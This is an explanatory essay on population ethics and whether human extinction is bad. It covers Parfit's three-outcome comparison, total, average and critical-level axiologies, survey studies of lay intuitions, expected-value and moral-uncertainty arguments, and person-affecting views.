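# Population ethics and the badness of human extinction

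## Parfit's comparison and the two ways extinction can be bad

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its questions range from whether a couple has any moral reason to have another child to whether the human species ought to continue. Human extinction falls under it because extinction would end the lives of everyone alive at the time and also prevent later generations from existing. Nearly everyone agrees that mass death would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of later generations would also be a loss. The usual argument for giving extinction risk special priority depends on the claim that it would.

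The debate takes its standard example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. On the book's last pages he compares three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills 100%

Parfit takes each outcome to be worse than the one above it, and he is interested in the size of the steps. He expected most people to say that the step from peace to 99% dead is bigger, but he held that the step from 99% to 100% is "very much greater".

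Parfit gives two grounds for this, which he attributes to different groups. Both groups start from the fact that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness in them, would point to the happiness that will now never exist. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. They would say that the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries. The two groups can value the same future differently. For example, a long, contented future in which nobody discovered anything would have most of the value utilitarians want, but the others would see very little value in it.

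Parfit did not deduce his verdict from a theory he accepted. He opens the same chapter by admitting that he had failed to find a satisfactory theory of beneficence, the part of morality concerned with making lives go well.

Suppose N people are alive, each death is equally bad, and d is the badness of one death. Going from peace to 99% dead then adds a loss of 0.99Nd. Going from 99% to 100% dead adds a loss of 0.01Nd plus L, where L is any further loss from humanity having no future. (This assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild.) Parfit is right only if L is greater than 0.98Nd. With eight billion people alive, the loss of the future would have to be worse than 7.84 billion deaths. Someone can therefore believe that the loss of the future is real and still disagree with Parfit, because they think it is smaller than that.

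### Going extinct and being extinct

The deaths occur during the process of extinction, while L belongs to the state that follows. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the process *going extinct* and the state *being extinct*, and compares them to dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or can mind both.

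Torres uses the distinction to sort positions into three groups. Nearly everyone thinks a catastrophe is worse the larger the share of humanity it kills. The groups differ about how its badness changes when that share reaches 100%.

Equivalence theorists hold that the badness of extinction is exactly the badness of going extinct. One reason they give is that nobody would be left to suffer from humanity's absence. On this view, "extinction" is only a name for the highest possible death toll. Torres leans towards this view, with some sympathy for the other two, and stresses that it does not imply indifference to extinction. A catastrophe that killed everyone would still be the worst possible, and people who knew that everything was ending might feel a despair that ordinary disasters do not cause.

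Further-loss theorists think that killing everyone would be worse than killing nearly everyone by more than the extra deaths alone, but they disagree about how much worse. Parfit thinks the difference is enormous. Some of these theorists count the lost happiness, while others count the projects that generations share and would leave unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. Still others think the universe would be poorer without the only beings known to act for moral reasons.

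Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans, but most of them condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, in which people stop having children. A few environmental radicals have called for murdering everyone, but Torres treats them as a fringe.

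### Extinction by choice

Voluntary extinction is a better test of these positions than violent extinction, which almost everyone in all three groups would call bad. Suppose that everyone freely decides to have no children, and the last people die of old age.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". Parfit cites him as condemning the destruction of mankind, though the crime Sidgwick describes involves no killing. Sidgwick's verdict assumes that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. He did not object to any one person staying celibate, since enough other people want children that the population is in no danger. Celibacy is permissible partly because of the belief that few will follow the example.

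Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, also argued as a utilitarian but reached the opposite conclusion. On his reading of the theory, whenever someone has a duty, it must be possible to say on whose account they have it. If a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy, there is no child whom they have failed. A happy person's birth may be good for parents or neighbours, but the child's own happiness gives nobody a duty to create it. He thought that the misery of a wretched child, however, would give the couple a duty not to have it, an asymmetry that has since become a problem in its own right. He concluded that a universe with people in it is not as such morally better than one without them, and that preferring one or the other is a matter of taste.

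Narveson later reports, in *Population and Having Children Now*, that he has given up utilitarianism. He now says that the existence of people leading good lives is good and gives us a reason to create them, though still not a duty. It is hard to say whether this makes him a further-loss theorist. When he asks why the goodness of such lives should matter to the rest of us, he appeals to the feelings of parents and benevolent people and to the benefits that newcomers bring to others, but an empty world would have no others to benefit. His shift does show that whether extinction would be bad is a separate question from whether choosing it would be wrong, since someone can hold that a childless ending would be worse than survival and also that nobody would do wrong by choosing it.

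In practice, voluntary extinction could make the last people alive suffer. Benatar thinks their lives might be so miserable that creating some further people, to make the extinction gradual, could be justified. Narveson allowed in 1967 that people might have a duty to have children if the existing population would suffer without them. To set this problem aside, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. The ethicist Jeff McMahan thinks the outcome would be worse if everyone took it. Since everyone alive gains from the pill, he reasons, what makes the outcome worse must be the fate of the people who could have had good lives and never will. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, replies that he has left out a step, because one can agree that merely possible people matter and still deny that missing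 out on life counts against a world in which the person never exists. She holds, with some restrictions, that extinction is in itself neither better nor worse than survival.

### Why the numbers matter

Sidgwick and Narveson both cared about happiness, so the source of their disagreement must lie elsewhere. A few terms help to locate it.

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the person living it. Parfit lists three accounts of welfare, based on happiness, the fulfilment of desires, and a set of objective goods such as knowledge, and notes that happiness counts for something on all three. An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, not of what people ought to do. The *total view* is the axiology on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more welfare, summed over everyone who ever lives. On a *person-affecting view*, the moral weight of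 someone's welfare depends on whether they exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, so creating happy people is not in itself a reason to act. Sidgwick's verdict fits the total view, and Narveson's 1967 verdict fits a person-affecting view.

These views are hard to tell apart as long as the same people exist in every outcome. According to the online introduction *Population Ethics*, utilitarians agree that with a fixed population we should promote the sum of well-being. A higher total is then also a higher average, and the total can rise only if somebody's life goes better. So a doctor choosing between two treatments for the same patients doesn't have to decide which of these facts matters.

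Glover's pill forces the question. Roberts gives the existing people a welfare of 8 each if humanity stays fertile and 10 each if everyone takes the pill; the later people, if there are any, get 10. Say that eight billion people are alive and that a hundred billion would follow. (Adding the figures up asks more of them than Roberts does, who needs only their order.)

| | Humanity stays fertile | Everyone takes the pill |
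|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1,064 billion | 80 billion |
| Average welfare | 9.85 | 10 |
| Welfare of each person now alive | 8 | 10 |

Refusing the pill is much better by total welfare, but taking it is better by average welfare or by the welfare of people now alive. Even complete agreement about how to compare outcomes for a fixed population would not settle which of these measures to use.

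Narveson made the same point with a story in which the king of Fervia announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the kingdom. The average does go up, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thought that a couple who expect to raise the general happiness by having a happy child make the same mistake as the king. A defender of the total view would answer that this is no mistake, because the new person's happiness is itself an improvement, and the story does not settle whether that is so.

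### Whether the public agrees with Parfit

Parfit guessed that most people would not share his judgment, but nobody tested this for 35 years, until Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) published *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The same people only weakly supported the idea underlying the total view, that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

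In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 members of the British public to five groups. Each person ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of a population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. By the earlier calculation, this change also makes Parfit's answer easier to reach, because the further loss now has to outweigh the deaths of 60% of humanity instead of 98%.

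The team then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The percentages cover only people who gave the expected ranking, who made up 78% to 92% of each group.

| Version | What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
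| Reminder | It kills people; participants should consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | It kills people; if humanity survives, it has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit correctly guessed how most people would answer the plain question. Schubert and colleagues explain the rest of the pattern by what people attend to. Most participants focus on the victims, and judged by the harm to them, 80% dead is nearly as bad as 100%. Concern for victims has less influence when the victims are zebras or when the catastrophe kills nobody. Participants also tend to overlook the long-term consequences until someone mentions them.

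The evidence for the reminder is good in both countries. The evidence from sterilization is weaker, because the American difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). The sterilization version is the closest the study came to voluntary extinction, but it is not very close, because the catastrophe leaves people no choice. The utopia version had the largest effect, but it combines Parfit's two grounds. Participants read that future people would be much happier and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell which of the two influenced them.

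Among University of Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was 37% on the plain question and 77% on the utopia version. On the plain question, this judgment was more common among people who named reducing existential risk (roughly, the risk of extinction or of a permanently ruined future) as their most important cause. Of the 28 in this group who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. They may have chosen the cause because they already held this judgment, or they may have come to hold it through their involvement with the cause.

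No outside team seems to have rerun Parfit's comparison. The closest later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the original. It surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample and let people answer "neither good nor bad". Between 66% and 70% called extinction within the next hundred years bad, between 21% and 27% chose the neutral answer, and fewer than one in ten called it good. On average, participants thought extinction bad even if it involved no suffering, which is hard to reconcile with a pure equivalence view. Yet when Americans ranked eight social issues by importance, they put reducing extinction risk below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

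These percentages can't settle whether Parfit was right, since a majority can be mistaken about what matters. But they cast doubt on a common kind of argument, in which a philosopher describes a case and treats the reader's reaction as evidence. If the share of people who react a certain way goes from 23% to 50% after a short reminder, their reaction is weak evidence for either side. Schubert (2019), in a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concedes that lay views on this question may be "relatively unstable".

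Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful reflection might bring people closer to Parfit, noting that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking agreed with him more often. This is some evidence, but reminding participants to consider the long run also hints at what the questioner thinks is important. An equivalence theorist can add that participants were right to leave out the long run at first. The surveys give better evidence about where disagreement comes from. In the first American sample, the better people expected the future to be, the worse they judged extinction (a correlation of 0.51), so part of the apparent moral disagreement may be about what the future will be like.

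## The total view and the value of lives never lived

A simple formula expresses the total view:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here V is the value of an outcome, n is the number of people who ever live in it, and each w is the welfare of one whole life. A life is worth living if its welfare is above zero and not worth living if it is below zero. Adding someone with a welfare of 5 raises the total by 5, whether there are ten other people or ten trillion. The further loss L in Parfit's comparison is the total welfare of everyone who would have lived later.

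The formula alone does not make extinction a priority. The usual argument needs five premises:

1. Each additional life worth living makes the world better.
2. If humanity survives, there could be a vast number of future lives.
3. Those lives would on balance be worth living.
4. People alive today can change the odds of survival.
5. We should choose by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

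Only the claim about additional lives comes from the total view. Someone who holds that view can reject the conclusion by rejecting any of the other claims.

### Counting future people

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people were still to come, or five billion per century, if humanity lasted ten million years, roughly the lifetime of a successful species. If every lost life counts equally, whether it ends early or never begins, then in a world of eight billion people, Parfit's war that kills 99% would mean the loss of 7.92 billion lives. Killing the survivors too would add 80 million lives and, if they would have recovered, Sagan's 500 trillion. This additional loss is about 63,000 times as large as the first.

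On the same numbers, lowering the probability of extinction by only 1 in 62,500 saves 8 billion lives in expectation, as many as there are people alive.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the number of lives at stake far higher, at 10^58 or more, counting human minds that run on computers throughout the reachable universe.

Each year of delay in settling space loses a year of happy lives, which is an extremely large loss if the future could be that large. Bostrom accepted this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but argued that utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development, not its pace. Suppose that a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total value, which is worth a delay of ten million years, since each year of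 delay loses only a billionth. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction itself, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry points out. Bostrom's reasoning here counts all possible people equally; the next section covers his 2026 paper on the interests of people alive now.

### What the large numbers leave out

Sagan's 500 trillion people will exist only if nothing destroys humanity for ten million years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) grants the total view for the sake of argument but objects to this way of counting. Extinction is a danger in every century, and our actions mostly affect the risk in our own. If the risk is always r per century, humanity lasts 1/r centuries on average. The value of surviving this century is then only the value of the centuries we can expect to follow it.

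Applied to Sagan's five billion lives per century, this correction has large effects:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future people | Parfit's second step compared with the first | Value of cutting this century's risk by 1 in 62,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for ten million years | 500 trillion | 63,000 times as big | 8 billion lives |
| 0.1% | 5 trillion | 630 times | 80 million lives |
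| 1% | 500 billion | 63 times | 8 million lives |
| 20% | 25 billion | 3 times | 400,000 lives |

Parfit's judgment still holds in the bottom row, though by a modest margin. The case for spending money on extinction risk is weakened much more, because the same cut in risk is worth 20,000 times less than in the top row. The 20% figure is not outlandish, since several well-known estimates of existential risk for this century lie between 15% and 20%.

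Thorstad thinks Bostrom made this mistake in 2013, when he wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. The claim assumes that 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to get its extinction risk below about two in a million per century and keep it there, so the reduction Bostrom describes is far larger than it sounds.

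The correction can also change which projects look worth funding. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that a $250 billion biosecurity programme might cost as little as 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century and a programme that reduces risk only in this century, their most favourable estimate rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

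So the more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries are, the less they should expect to gain from surviving this one. A pessimist about the present who still expects a vast number of future lives needs a reason to think that the danger will pass. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before acquiring the wisdom and safeguards to live with that power, and that such a period can't last more than a few centuries, because either we perish or the risk falls. If the risk falls far enough and stays low, the expected number of future lives is again something like Sagan's figure. That estimate therefore depends heavily on a prediction about risk in the distant future.

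Thorstad also doubts that there would be so many people in each century. Birth rates are below replacement in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 children per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors rebuilding the population. If the 1% who survived his war also had 1.66 children per woman, they would have at most about 300 million descendants. The war that killed 99% would already have prevented nearly all future births, so killing the remaining 1% would make a much smaller difference.

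Population forecasts over centuries are weak evidence, and survivors of such a war might well have larger families. Thorstad's demographic argument also leaves out digital minds, and Bostrom's figure of 10^58 depends on them.

### Whether the future would be good

On the total view, the value of the future is the number of lives in it multiplied by their average welfare. If that average is below zero, a longer future is worse.

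In 2011, at the end of the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit returned to the question of whether the good in all of history would outweigh the suffering. He leaned towards yes, but wrote only that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that this is a much weaker claim than saying they will.

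The evidence about people alive today is fairly encouraging. In one international survey, about 84% of respondents called themselves very happy or quite happy, although Benatar and others suspect people overrate their own lives. Whether animals have good lives is harder to judge. American farms produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. Some observers think these birds have the worst lives of any farm animal, but the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk concluded that the birds' lives are worth living. Humans also reduce the number of wild animals. On the total view, this is a loss if those animals have good lives and a gain if their lives are mostly suffering, and nobody knows which is true.

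Optimists can reply that the present is a poor guide to the future, since later generations could give up factory farming and cure most diseases. But Ord, one of the most hopeful writers on the subject, describes the future he pictures as potential rather than prophecy. A defender of the total view who takes these doubts seriously has reason to work on improving the future as well as preventing extinction.

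### Whether more good lives make the world better

On the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and found it very hard to accept. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, illustrates it with small numbers. Ten people with decent lives, each with a welfare of 10, have a total welfare of 100. If 101 people are barely surviving in poverty, each with a welfare of 1, their total is 101, so the total view implies that the second population is better.

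In the lecture slides *Extinction risk and population ethics*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) defends the total view. She stresses that the Repugnant Conclusion is hypothetical, and that we need not infer from it that we should in practice let the population grow until lives are barely worth living. Rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion also doesn't settle whether extinction is bad, because one can refuse to trade ten good lives for 101 poor ones and still think that ten good lives are better than none. But anyone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion needs an alternative. The table gives the value of four populations on the total view and two rivals.

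| Population | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| 101 people at 1 | 101 | 1 | −303 |
| 10 people at 10, plus 100 at 1 | 200 | 1.8 | −240 |
| 10 people at 10, plus one at −1 | 99 | 9 | 55 |

The *average view* ranks outcomes by average lifetime welfare, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But in the last two rows, adding one person whose life is not worth living lowers the average less than adding a hundred people whose lives are just worth living, so the average view ranks the first addition as better. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Greaves regards it as unacceptable.

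On the average view, human survival is good if future people will be better off than the average person in history. They may well be. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, point out that living standards have improved over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would raise the average. But the size of the future hardly matters on this view. Suppose the hundred billion people born so far had an average welfare of 2 and everyone from now on will have 5. Another trillion people would bring the average to 4.7, and Sagan's 500 trillion would bring it to just under 5.

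The average has to include everyone who has ever lived, which leads to the Egyptology objection. If archaeologists discovered that the ancient Egyptians were much happier than we thought, the historical average would go up and humanity's survival would become less valuable. It is hard to believe that the reasons for preventing extinction depend on Egyptology. The example is Parfit's, though Jeff McMahan made the underlying point first. Including wild animals in the average may have even stranger results. Mogensen notes that if most animals have had bad lives, survival could raise the average even if future lives were not worth living, as long as they were less bad than the average.

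On a *critical-level view*, we subtract a fixed amount from the welfare of each life and then add up the results. With a critical level of 4, a life with welfare 10 adds 6 to the value of the world, and a life with welfare 1 takes away 3. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion too, but the last two rows of the table show that it also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion.

Critical-level views can reverse the total view's conclusion about extinction. Suppose Sagan's 500 trillion people would each have a welfare of 3. Their existence would be worth 1,500 trillion on the total view, but minus 500 trillion on a view with a critical level of 4. On the second view, leaving aside the harm to people who exist now, it would be better if humanity died out, even though all 500 trillion would be glad to be alive.

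Defenders can avoid this by setting the critical level low, but then they have to accept something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. If they set it high, Mogensen argues, nearly all animal lives probably fall below it, and the world would be better without them. He also considers the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by copies of human minds, many of which would exist for only a few minutes or hours to do a single task. A total view could rate that world very highly, but on a critical-level view it looks like a moral catastrophe, because lives that short don't reach the critical level.

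The critical level affects what we should do even when future lives are well above it. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, imagines a donor who can fund one of two projects. There is a 90% chance that humanity survives this century, and if it does, 10^16 people will live with an average welfare of 10. One project cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. (The paper's text has 9.99%, but its calculation uses 9.9%.) The other raises average future welfare from 10 to 10.01. On the total view, reducing extinction risk is slightly better, by 9.01 × 10^16 to 9.009 × 10^16. With a critical level of 4, improving the future is slightly better, by 5.409 × 10^16 to 5.406 × 10^16. Raising the welfare of future people adds the same value on both views, but an extra life at 10 is worth 10 on the total view and only 6 on the critical-level view.

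One can also keep the total view and escape the Repugnant Conclusion. Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel have revived the idea of dividing welfare into two kinds, roughly higher and lower pleasures, and letting any difference in the higher kind outweigh every difference in the lower. No number of drab lives can then match the value of one rich life. As Mogensen points out, this would also let the best human lives outweigh any number of chickens whose lives are slightly bad. But it may not be plausible that no amount of mild suffering could outweigh one excellent life.

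Difficulties like these are to be expected. According to Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, theorists have drawn up various lists of attractive conditions and proved, for each list, that no axiology can meet every condition on it. Sakamoto constructs a rule that avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, but the rule implies that adding one person with zero welfare to certain happy populations makes things worse, however much everyone else gains. A bad implication is therefore not enough to refute the total view, since each of its rivals has one too. The next section discusses those who reject the first premise in a more basic way because they hold the neutrality intuition, on which adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

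### Expected value and moral uncertainty

Survival is a gamble, and some people are willing to give up expected value to avoid the worst outcomes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew built a model in which a long, miserable future is a hundred times less likely than an equally long and happy one. Survival clearly has the higher expected value, but an agent who gives moderately more weight to bad outcomes should prefer extinction. Mogensen replies that extinction is a gamble too, because animals would go on living and something worse than us might take our place. When he adds uncertainty about how much welfare there is elsewhere in the universe, even very risk-averse agents in Pettigrew's model prefer survival.

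Nobody can be sure which axiology is correct, but people still have to act. Greaves and Ord explore the proposal that we should treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and weight the value that each axiology assigns to an option by our credence (degree of belief) in that axiology.

In their main example, humanity can expect to last another million years, and seven billion new people are born each century. The present generation could reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare, which is equivalent to losing 7 million lives. The expected gain is 700 million lives on the total view and nothing on a simple person-affecting view. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the net loss on the person-affecting view. Someone who finds the person-affecting view far more plausible should still make the sacrifice, as long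 as their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

The imbalance grows without limit as the population increases. On the total view, the value of avoiding extinction keeps rising with the number of people, while on the average view, for instance, it approaches a ceiling. If the population is large enough, any credence above zero in the total view is enough for that view to determine the overall verdict.

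The result of this example depends on the size of later risks, as Thorstad's point suggests. An expected future of a million years corresponds to a constant extinction risk of only 1 in 10,000 per century. If the risk were 1% per century, the expected gain would fall to 7 million lives, equal to the sacrifice, and even someone certain of the total view would have no reason to make it.

Strictly, the view that prevails is a blend of the total view and critical-level views. A 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical level of 5 are equivalent to a 50% credence in a critical level of 1. If future lives would be only modestly good, the blended view could count just as strongly against survival. The result also requires a common scale for comparing what is at stake on different theories. In their example, Greaves and Ord assume that a given benefit to an existing person has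 the same value on both views. Other philosophers would rescale the theories so that each has equal influence on the choice at hand, and Mogensen shows that no theory can then overpower another when there are only two options.

Critics see the takeover as a form of fanaticism, because people end up following a theory they think is almost certainly false merely because it assigns the largest values. The same thing can happen with uncertainty about facts. If 10^58 lives are at stake, a one-in-10^40 chance of securing them is worth more, in expectation, than saving everyone alive. Bostrom himself illustrates the problem with Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. However unlikely he is to pay, he can always promise a reward large enough to give handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

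Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who reject the whole method for this reason. They reply that their extinction case is more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even though the chance of a claim is small. They think that, given the state of the debate, nobody should have a credence in the total view as low as one in a million, and that 1% is a more reasonable minimum. That is a fair defence of an example with a million-year future, but a much weaker defence of arguments that rely on 10^58 lives and minute probabilities. Greaves and Ord also admit that their method leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion even for people who think the total view is almost certainly false, and that this result does look like the mugging.

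## Person-affecting views and the interests of people alive now

The neutrality intuition is that the birth of a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. If this is right, the lost happiness of people who will never exist adds nothing to the further loss L in Parfit's comparison.

The philosopher John Broome rejects this intuition but notes that it fits ordinary practice well. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined welfare is far greater than their own. Yet people routinely ignore these descendants when judging the value of safer roads. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, suspect that we ignore them because we know so little about them. When we can foresee the effect on future people, as with genetic screening for disabilities, we do take it into account.

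### Making neutrality precise

On the simplest person-affecting view, adding a happy person is exactly as good as adding nobody. Suppose we could add someone to the world with a welfare of 8, or add the same person with a welfare of 100, without affecting anyone else. If each addition is exactly as good as adding nobody, then the two additions are exactly as good as each other. But adding the person with a welfare of 100 is clearly better. This objection comes from Broome, and Greaves repeats it. It is decisive against this version of the view.

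Another option is to say that the worlds with and without the extra person are incomparable: neither is better, and they are not equally good. This avoids the contradiction, because two things can both be incomparable with a third and still differ in value. Greaves objects to a broad version of this view, which holds that worlds with different numbers of people are never comparable. A million very happy people would then be no better than a million and one people in misery.

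A narrower form applies only to the addition of good lives. It has a strange consequence, which Mogensen illustrates with examples like these:

| Outcome | Welfare of a person who exists anyway | Welfare of an extra person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

B only adds a good life to A, so by neutrality it is not worse than A. C is better than B, since it has more welfare and shares it equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though the person who exists anyway is worse off in C. The extra life cancels out that person's loss. It can also cancel out a gain. E is not better than A, again by neutrality. But E is better than D, so D can't be better than A either, even though the person who exists anyway is better off in D. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

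Presentism avoids these puzzles by counting only the welfare of people alive now. But it gives us no reason to prefer a blissful future to a hellish one after everyone now alive is dead, and Greaves rejects it for that reason. Necessitarianism is less restrictive, since it counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, but it also ignores people whose existence depends on the choice. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, describes a woman who makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If the welfare of those extra people doesn't count, she acts wrongly, which is hard to believe.

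Cases like this lead many philosophers to the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason, for their sake, to create happy ones. The usual defence, like Narveson's argument about the childless couple, is that only people who exist can have a complaint. Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, thinks the asymmetry reflects how much having a child demands of people and is not fundamental.

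### Different people and divided people

A child conceived a month later would have been a different child, so any large policy eventually changes who is born. This leads to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose we can create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. If we create Unhealthy, we make nobody worse off, because Unhealthy could not have existed otherwise and has a life just worth living.

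*Narrow* person-affecting views therefore permit either choice. *Wide* views treat Healthy and Unhealthy as counterparts, as if they were one person who could be better or worse off, and require us to create Healthy. This seems right, but it fits badly with the idea behind person-affecting views, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Treating possible people as counterparts also allows a wide view to give great weight to how well off future people are while giving none to whether any exist.

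Part of the appeal of person-affecting views is that they limit what morality can demand of us. Thornley imagines that everyone alive could give up a wonderful life for one barely worth living, to improve the odds of a future containing 10^17 wonderful lives. Person-affecting views never require this sacrifice, but on the total view we should make it for an extra chance of about eight in a hundred million. (The paper gives eight in ten million, but dividing eight billion by 10^17 gives the smaller figure.)

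Thornley argues that this advantage disappears if people can divide. Suppose that surgeons could split Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of her body, so that two people, Lefty and Righty, both continued her mental life. Without the operation, Anna has a welfare of 80. With it, she has 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty have 100 each afterwards. A person-affecting view has to say whether Lefty and Righty are extra people:

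- **If they are extra**, a view that forbids harming existing people to create new ones tells us not to operate, because Anna's own figure falls from 80 to 70. Yet the operation seems good for Anna. She would gain if only Lefty woke up, and it is hard to see how Righty waking up too could spoil this.
- **If they are not extra**, their welfare counts in full, and the problems of the total view return. We should split people with wonderful lives into a large enough number of successors whose lives are barely worth living. If humans reproduced by dividing, we should also make the enormous sacrifice for our remote successors.

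Counting each successor at half weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Anna would have 80 without splitting. If she splits, she would have 10 before the split, and her successors, Lefty and Righty, would have 60 each. Half weights give the split a value of 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so on this view we should not split her. But a split that gave Anna 10, Lefty 90 and Righty 10 would be better for her than 80, since her 10 and Lefty's 90 alone come to 100. A split that gave both successors 60 would be better still.

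Defenders can reply that a sacrifice for our own successors is not so objectionable, because it benefits the people who make it. Thornley admits to having no argument against this, only a different reaction to the case. The reply seems good, since benefits to existing people are what matters on these views. Defenders could also blame the rule that we add up welfare, or the rule that we must always do what is best. This is less promising, because a defender of the total view could drop the same rules and escape the original problems too.

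### Whether the asymmetry favours extinction

Nils Holtug, quoted by Simon Knutsson, imagines a generation that would be equally happy with or without children. Perhaps one in every 100,000 of their descendants would be miserable, or five billion of Sagan's 500 trillion future people. Under the asymmetry, these miserable lives seem to count against having children, while the happy lives count for nothing. It would then be better if they had no children and humanity ended.

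Benatar reaches the same conclusion from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure within each life. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. The pain in a life is therefore a disadvantage compared with never existing, while the pleasure is no advantage. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that it is always better never to come into existence.

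Mogensen replies that both arguments assume that combining something bad with something neutral always gives something bad. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry already has reason to deny this, as greedy neutrality shows. Suppose we add two people to the world, each with a welfare of 1. By neutrality, this doesn't make the world worse. It would be better if the same two people had −1 and 5, since the second gains more than the first loses. So adding one person at −1 and another at 5 doesn't make the world worse either, even though one of them has negative welfare.

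A similar argument works against Benatar. He accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain, say with a welfare of 1 in each of two periods, is no worse than never existing. A life with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second seems better than this life, so it can't be worse than never existing. To reject this argument, Benatar would have to deny that a little pain can ever be worth greater happiness at another time.

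This stops the asymmetry from favouring extinction, but it doesn't make survival better. The philosopher Johann Frick accepts neutrality and holds that survival is valuable because of the value of humanity as a whole, not the happiness of additional people. Mogensen warns that greedy neutrality may cancel out this value too, as it cancelled out the gain in outcome D.

In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) distinguishes reasons that require us to act from reasons that only justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. This distinction gives a more natural account of Holtug's case, because the happiness of future people could justify having children despite the risk that a few will be miserable, without requiring anyone to have them. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and might prevent 10^16 lives, and Thomas says that, according to the asymmetry, the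 deaths are what really matter.

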